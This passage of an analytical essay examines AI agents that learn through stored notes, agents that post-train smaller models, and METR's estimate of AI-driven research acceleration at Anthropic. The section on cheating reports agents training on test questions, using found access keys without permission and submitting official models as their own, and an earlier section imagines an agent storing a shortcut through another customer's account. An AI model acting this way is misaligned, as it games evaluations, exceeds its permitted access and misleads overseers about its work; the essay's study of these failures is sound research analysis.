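The average effect was still positive. Over four sequences of tasks, GEPA finished 3.7 points above the starting agent, ReasoningBank 2.5 and Meta-Harness 1.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind are incomplete continual learners. That is fair, but the interference looks easier to repair than forgetting in weights. A one-sentence instruction to ask if a detail is missing and otherwise proceed could reconcile the two groups of requests.

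Meta-Harness tests each edit only on the kind of task it is currently learning, so it cannot detect damage to older tasks. Running a sample of old tasks before accepting an edit would provide evidence of such damage, but would require more tests as the collection grows. The tests must also be large enough to give reliable results. After practicing on the Formula 1 questions, Meta-Harness scored 4.5 points lower on them than it had at the start, even though it accepted only edits that had improved a validation score.

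### Opening the note and following it

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated the skill of writing updates from the skill of using them. They had seven models write the updates and six models do the tasks, in many pairings, so they could tell whether a small gain came from poor updates or from a model that used good ones poorly.

The smallest model used to write skills, Qwen3.5-9B, did surprisingly well. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 without a skill left out a necessary filter and scored 0.67. With a skill written by either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus itself, Opus included the filter and scored 1.0. On all three benchmarks, the best and worst skill writers differed by at most 3.1 points on average.

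That range is small compared with the 36-point difference on one benchmark between the strongest and weakest of the three models that used these updates, but less so compared with the gains themselves. On SkillsBench, a test of using skills in many subjects, the small model's updates added 3.8 points, Opus's added 2.3 and those of the much larger Qwen3-235B added 1.5. Good updates therefore seem worth having, but a model's general ability is a poor guide to which models will write them.

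Models differed much more in how well they used the notes. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained as much as 19.3 points from updates, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained at most 4.4. The weaker model loaded skills only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. When weak models did load a skill, they also drifted from its instructions during a task more than four times as fast as strong models. In the flight example, an assistant might read the note, deal with several other requests and then guess the date anyway.

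The failure to open notes seems to mostly go away with better models, but Opus still gained only 2.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. Lin and colleagues attribute strong models' small gains to a ceiling, since these models already solve most of the tasks. The benchmark's faulty tests would lower that ceiling further. Harder tasks might reveal larger benefits, but we can't tell how large from these experiments.

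The flat results for writing are less encouraging for recursive self-improvement. If better notes improve an agent's task performance without making it better at writing notes, each round adds to performance but doesn't strengthen the next round. An agent could still keep notes on how to write notes, as the *MetaSkill-Evolve* agents in effect did when they revised their improvement policy. Lin and colleagues kept the writing instructions fixed, so they did not test this.

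### Unsafe habits in stored experience

An agent that stores whatever its evaluator marks as a success can become less safe as it accumulates experience, because it will also store shortcuts that the evaluator overlooked. Suppose the flight assistant avoids a slow identity check by using another customer's verified account. If the evaluator looks only at whether the booking went through, the assistant may save this as an efficient method and retrieve it for similar requests. This can happen without an attack on the system or harmful training data.

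Pu and colleagues cite work in which attackers redirected an agent's later actions by poisoning its memories, and they warn that stored interactions may expose private information.

Developers can miss this kind of drift because the model hasn't changed. A safety test of the model alone would give the same result as before, even though the agent customers use now reads hundreds of additional instructions. The developer has to test the model together with its current notes, and repeat the test as the notes change. Deleting a bad note may not be enough if the agent wrote other notes while following it. A complete repair would restore all the notes from before the mistake, then add back the later ones that still pass testing.

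### What notes can carry

Amodei's argument that continual learning may be unnecessary rests partly on how much a model can take in through its context. A million-token window could hold about 55 sets of notes the length of the AppWorld set before that set collapsed, so space is not the immediate problem. Providers can also reduce the cost of reading long notes repeatedly by storing and reusing a model's processing of text that doesn't change. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with GPT-5.1, this cut the input cost of ACE's notes by 82.6%.

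Notes work best for information that the model lacks but could use immediately, such as a database's naming conventions or the location of a shop's full order history. In one of ReasoningBank's examples, an agent without memory looked only at recent orders and gave the wrong date for a customer's first purchase. When the agent had a stored lesson, it searched the full history and found the right date.

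General strategies transfer less reliably. WebArena has only 29 tasks that span several websites, and ReasoningBank helped two models complete one more of them each and a third model complete two more. Mind2Web gives better evidence because it is larger. On its 912 tasks from unfamiliar subject areas, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36.6% of the steps right with ReasoningBank and 31.9% without it. The share of tasks it completed without an error rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%, so the strategies helped with individual steps but rarely helped the agent complete a whole task.

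Skills that require practice are even harder to keep outside the weights. A model may read a correct explanation of a difficult proof technique and still be unable to apply it, just as Patel's saxophone student can't play from written advice. The weak models that loaded a skill and then stopped following it had a similar problem. More text would not help them much, but training might.

With long contexts and good notes, a model can therefore use many lessons without weight updates, mainly facts and procedures that fit its existing abilities. The case is weaker for an agent that has to handle years of varied work, because the evidence on interference comes from sequences of only 100 to 200 tasks and already shows substantial losses.

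### Moving lessons into the weights

The obvious compromise is to let an agent collect lessons as notes and then train the useful ones into the model. Notes would make new lessons available at once. Occasional training would keep the collection small and could also teach skills that the model can't apply just by reading about them.

SEAL and DiSC, described in the previous section, trained written material into the weights, but the models lost some of what they already knew. Both learned from supplied documents, which are usually more reliable than an agent's own conclusions about why it failed.

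Pu and colleagues describe MASS, a system that alternates between searching for better workflows and fine-tuning the model, which then carries out, improves and evaluates the next round of workflows. They report two of these cycles, which is too few to show that the benefit lasts. They also note that a model trained alongside its skill library can become specialised to those skills, and may then perform worse when someone changes the library. This would make it harder for an agent to edit its notes safely.

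None of these experiments shows a lasting benefit from moving an agent's own lessons into its weights. To test this directly, researchers could train a model's lessons from several hundred tasks into one copy, delete that copy's notes, and compare it with an untrained copy that kept its notes. They would repeat this with new lessons at least 20 times, testing early lessons and older abilities after every round. A third copy, trained on the raw attempts that produced the lessons but not on the lessons themselves, would show whether writing the notes had helped.

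The experiment should also reverse some of the lessons. If the airline starts to assume that a missing date means today, developers can update the agent with notes by editing one line. The trained model would need a new instruction that conflicts with its training, and it might follow that instruction at first but return to the old behavior during a long task. Developers might therefore want to train in only the lessons that have stayed true for a long time and keep the rest in editable notes.

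## What AI systems doing AI research show so far

The laboratories' argument depends on AI systems making the people who build the next model much faster, not on a model that can retrain itself or keep perfect notes. Controlled tests show which parts of the researchers' work agents can already do alone. Anthropic's internal records give some idea of how much faster models improve when agents and researchers work together.

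### Agents that train other models

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had coding agents post-train small models. For each task, an agent got a pretrained model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 processor, but no training data, starter code or settings. Each agent faced 28 tasks, one for each combination of four models and seven benchmarks. The researchers scored the finished models on the benchmarks' test questions.

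In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Gemma 3 4B better at writing Python functions. It chose public coding examples and wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test problems. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after more than five hours. With just under four hours left, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, completed a training run, supplied a missing configuration file and got a score of 28.7%, up from zero at the start. A last run raised the score to 37.3%. The whole attempt cost $4.62 in model fees.

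This is competent engineering under time pressure. But the last run used 30,000 examples instead of 20,000 and went through them twice instead of once, so its result could not show which change had helped. That hardly matters when the job ends after ten hours, but an agent would need this information to train the next model better.

To combine the benchmarks, Rank and colleagues give each one a weight:

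weight ∝ 1 / (score of the official version − score of the base model)

The official version is the one the model's developer post-trained. On each of the seven benchmarks, an agent covers some share of the distance from the base model to the official version. With these weights, the share it covers overall is the average of those seven shares. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original results, covered 36% overall.

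| Benchmark | Base model | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% | 89% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% | 61% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% | 20% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% | 12% |
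| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% | 9% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% | 36% |

The science result is weaker than it looks because guessing would score 25% on those questions, and Opus 4.6's training raised the models only to about that level. The base models had scored lower partly because they often failed to answer in the required form. Showing the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raised the weighted average to 18.1%, a gain about two thirds as large as the best agent's. These prompted models also scored higher than Opus 4.6's trained models on four of the seven benchmarks. Function calling was the only area where training by the agent clearly added something that examples could not.

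On that benchmark, agents even outscored the developers' own releases. One raised Gemma 3 4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version, and another raised SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official release. Rank and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because Google and Hugging Face were training general assistants that also had to chat, reason and refuse harmful requests. The agent's model only had to call functions, and its score would not have dropped if it had lost every other ability. The test therefore leaves out the part of post-training that Lambert considers over 90% of the challenge.

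Agents have improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, averaged 9.9%, only a little above the untrained models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores for newer agents on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. In its tests, the base model averages 4.5% and the official version 44.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, closing 79% of the gap between them, and the older GPT-5.5 reached 27.5%, closing 57%. These figures can't be compared directly with the four-model average, but they are strong evidence against the view that agents only learn to format answers.

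The newer results are also very uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol's model scored 93.5% on function calling, above the official version's 84.0%, but only 13.6% on creative writing, where the official version scored 49.2%. Claude Opus 4.8's model scored 37.2% on creative writing and 47.0% on function calling. Another model grades the creative writing, but agents did not do worst on every task graded this way. Opus 4.8's model beat the official version on health advice, which a model also grades.

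### Cheating on the training test

Some agents trained models on the test questions or used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Others downloaded an official post-trained model and submitted it as their own work. A language model checks each run for training on test data and for substituted models, and any run it flags receives the base model's score.

Cheating can raise an agent's score by more than the differences the benchmark is meant to measure. Opus 4.6 averages 23.2% without cheating, and the official models average 51.1%. If an agent submitted the official model undetected in one task out of ten, its average would rise by about 2.8 points, more than the 1.6 points that separate the first and second agents in the original ranking. Any claim that one agent trains models better than another therefore depends heavily on how often the judge misses cheating,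 and the miss rate would matter more in a loop that kept the higher-scoring agent.

Researchers have since raised scores by giving agents more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several of these systems. AutoTrainess breaks the job into explicit steps for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging, while DataMaster keeps a tree of alternative data sets and a memory of what worked. People designed this structure, so the gains partly reflect human knowledge of how to run a training project.

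RSI-Dojo moves closer to recursion by generating large numbers of runnable post-training tasks, so that developers can record agents' attempts and train a model on them. The model would then be better at post-training without special instructions. It is unclear whether such an agent could also train a successor that is even better at post-training, because the models it practises on are far smaller than the agent itself.

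### Research questions without a score

A benchmark gives an agent a defined goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

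Two projects are a very small sample. An agent whose work experts accepted half the time would still fail on both a quarter of the time. People who have already answered a question in their own way may also judge other answers harshly. But the agents failed at judging which results are worth having, which the laboratories themselves say people still do better, and their engineering was good enough that it is unlikely to explain the failures.

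### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Tests with fixed budgets leave out most of what a laboratory has, including its staff, its private data and enough computers to run thousands of experiments. The best outside evidence on AI research inside a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

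Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of its access to information at Anthropic. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures for training compute, staff numbers and spending on agents. It also saw internal surveys and documents about research AI systems had done on their own. METR held about 15 interviews, and its staff met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up in AI R&D. Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive in a small number of cases.

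Anthropic could also redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The high-level conclusions stayed in. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. His reason is serious, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement for the questions where the evidence is hardest to interpret. METR says its researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how the redacted evidence fits together.

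### Scores that rise nearly twice as fast

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as they had earlier, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

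The interval accounts for scatter in the scores, but the estimate also depends on other analytical choices. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first would make the headline figure too high, because Anthropic's earlier rate is the denominator. If the true earlier rate was 30% higher than the measured one, an acceleration of 1.9 would become about 1.5.

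People outside the AI companies can't see much of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 without the newest models in the Haiku 5.5 system card, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate.

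In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam objected in September that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. METR's report weakens the case that nothing has sped up, at least at Anthropic, but it doesn't answer Naam's point about research tasks, because AECI covers tasks with checkable answers. METR lists this as a reason it may overestimate the acceleration.

### What staff and internal measures add

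Anthropic also has several measures of its own, and they give very different numbers.

| Measure | Figure | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration in the Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times | The company measures itself |
| Acceleration in AECI, measured by METR | 1.9 times | The tasks have checkable answers |
| Lines of code per engineer per day, spring 2026, from Anthropic | 8 times | Counts quantity, not quality |
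| Staff estimates of their own productivity, October | About 12 times | Quick answers to informal polls |
| AI research that Claude "leads", August | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |

Anthropic says the figure for lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR treats the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster researcher does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR also criticised an earlier survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and found that the survey supported the report's conclusion poorly.

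In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt gives a strict but straightforward reading of a fourfold productivity gain, in which Anthropic would value its AI tools as much as having its staff do everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings. He thinks this was very unlikely to be true when Anthropic reported the gain.

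As with the March poll, Amdahl's formula can reconcile the staff's figure with a much smaller overall speed-up, because making 55% of the work 12 times faster only doubles the pace. According to the last row of the table, from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude leads 26% of the work. Even if that work took no time, by the same formula the overall pace would rise only by a factor of 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35, so a doubling must come largely from help with the work that people lead. Anthropic staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting and less through fully autonomous contributions.

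That makes the index a poor basis for predicting full automation. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead research by mid-2027 and be close to fully automating it at the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is like the work Claude has already taken over. But developers usually automate the easiest and best-defined work first, and McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

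### When a laboratory has to judge its own speed

The exact figure matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation plausibly accounts for the change. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted parts. Based on the public version, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

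In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

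METR reviewed the August report separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A benchmark trend cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The measurement is about as uncertain as the small gains in the self-editing experiments, but in this case the same company chooses the index, runs the models and faces the consequences of crossing the threshold. METR's staff could at least see the unpublished version and disagree. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy.

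### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A company can speed up by buying more computers or hiring more people. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, Anthropic without AI would work at about 1.2 times its old pace, and AI would be raising the pace by about 60%. With the same 80% and METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, AI would be raising the pace by 23% to 114%. Even the low end is slightly above the 15–20% that Amodei gave as Anthropic's total speed-up in February, although he was not using this index. The middle of the range would be a large change in eight months.

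The result also surprised people who had thought carefully about the question. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This counts against the stronger versions of the friction argument. It does not contradict Lambert's forecast, which allowed for a year or more of rapid progress, but the linear progress he predicted now has to start after a noticeable acceleration.

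Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR credits AI with too much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, separates the computing that trains a finished model from the computing that researchers use to test ideas. METR's statement concerns the first, and his argument concerns the second. A researcher with ten times as many ideas needs more experiments to find out which ones work, so a company whose staff become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

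pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems. If compute stayed fixed, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace, and a true 12-fold gain in productivity would multiply the pace by 3.9. This is well above METR's estimate, which is another reason to doubt the polls.

Tadepalli concludes that counting the extra R&D compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. For example, if effective labour and R&D compute grew by the same factor, the exponents imply that labour produced 55% of their joint effect. If that joint effect is the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, labour accounts for 44% of the total.

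According to Tadepalli, the acceleration will continue only with a growing supply of processors, which the model cannot provide for itself. Predictions about the next few years therefore have to account for that supply, even though AI may have caused the acceleration so far, since Anthropic would not have wanted the extra computers without it.

### When acceleration would feed itself

In July, METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new economic model of AI research. The model addresses whether the feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself. Greenblatt's formula illustrates what a condition for this looks like, although their model may use a different equation.

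Suppose each doubling of software capability makes effective research labour *m* times as great. Suppose it also makes further progress *h* times as hard, because researchers find the easier ideas first. With R&D compute fixed, each doubling multiplies the pace by

*m*^0.55 / *h*

Progress accelerates by itself only if this is more than 1. With *m* = 2 and *h* = 1.3, it is 1.13, and each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before. With *h* = 1.6, it is 0.92, and each doubling takes about 9% longer. In the first case, all future doublings together would take less than nine times as long as the first, so capability would pass every limit in a finite period. No physical process does that, so at some point, which the formula doesn't predict, *m* must fall, *h* must rise or compute must run short.

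Assuming fixed exponents is also generous, because it implies that enough clever labour can make up for any shortage of computers. If some experiments have to run at full size, more labour stops helping once researchers can design the best possible set of experiments for the machines they have. This is another case of Amdahl's limit, with computing as the part that doesn't speed up.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It says it is not confident in this assessment and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived. Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even with no significant bottleneck, progress could continue at twice the old pace for a year without accelerating further.

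Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But METR measured only one increase in Anthropic's pace, which can't show compounding by itself. If the pace goes from 1 to 2 and stays there, AI assistance has produced one large improvement, much as a better programming language might. Compounding would mean that each gain helps produce a bigger one, so the pace would go from 1 to 2 and then to 4. A second increase, if there is one, will appear in models that Anthropic is training now, though rising R&D compute could produce the same curve.

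### Taking people out of the loop

At Anthropic, people still do much of what the self-training systems could not do reliably. They judge results, work out what caused a gain and decide what goes into the next training run. The data METR saw included attributions of progress to particular staff members.

The acceleration is real, but it comes from models and people working together, so it doesn't show how much the three obstacles would slow models working alone. Developers could find out by removing the human contribution one part at a time.

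PostTrainBench would need only a small change to test judgement. One group of agents would get the benchmark, as they do now. Another group would get a written description of what users want and have to build its own test from that description, while the researchers kept the benchmark hidden. If models started at 5% on the benchmark and reached an average of 36% in the first group and 20% in the second, access to the benchmark would account for about half of the first group's gain.

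Testing whether an agent can assign credit to its own changes would take a few more training runs. In the Gemma example, the agent first trained the model on 20,000 examples for one pass, then on 30,000 examples for two passes. Training on 20,000 examples for two passes and on 30,000 for one would show what each change contributed. Before doing those runs, researchers could ask an agent to predict the results from its log, and compare its predictions with an experienced engineer's. An agent that predicted well could learn from its own projects without someone telling it what had worked.

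To test retention, an agent could train the same small model for a different benchmark in each round, then have it scored on all seven at the end. The agent would know in advance that earlier abilities counted. Opus 4.6's specialised models would probably do badly on this test, which would also allow a much fairer comparison with the official versions, since those have to do everything at once.

A laboratory could run a larger version on its own research. Agents alone would approve a random half of the proposed changes to a training recipe, and people would approve the other half. Each half would get the same compute and produce its own mid-sized model. Reviewers would check the agents' half only for unsafe changes. If the models were equally good over several generations, on tests that neither the agents nor the reviewers had seen, human approval would no longer be adding anything measurable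 to that part of the work.

Even then, faster progress could come from a growing stock of computers. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to hold R&D compute and staff hours fixed while successive models took over more of the research, which could set it back against competitors. If the pace of progress still kept rising, that would be direct evidence of the feedback that recursive self-improvement requires. If it levelled off, that would show how much of Anthropic's present acceleration comes from adding processors.
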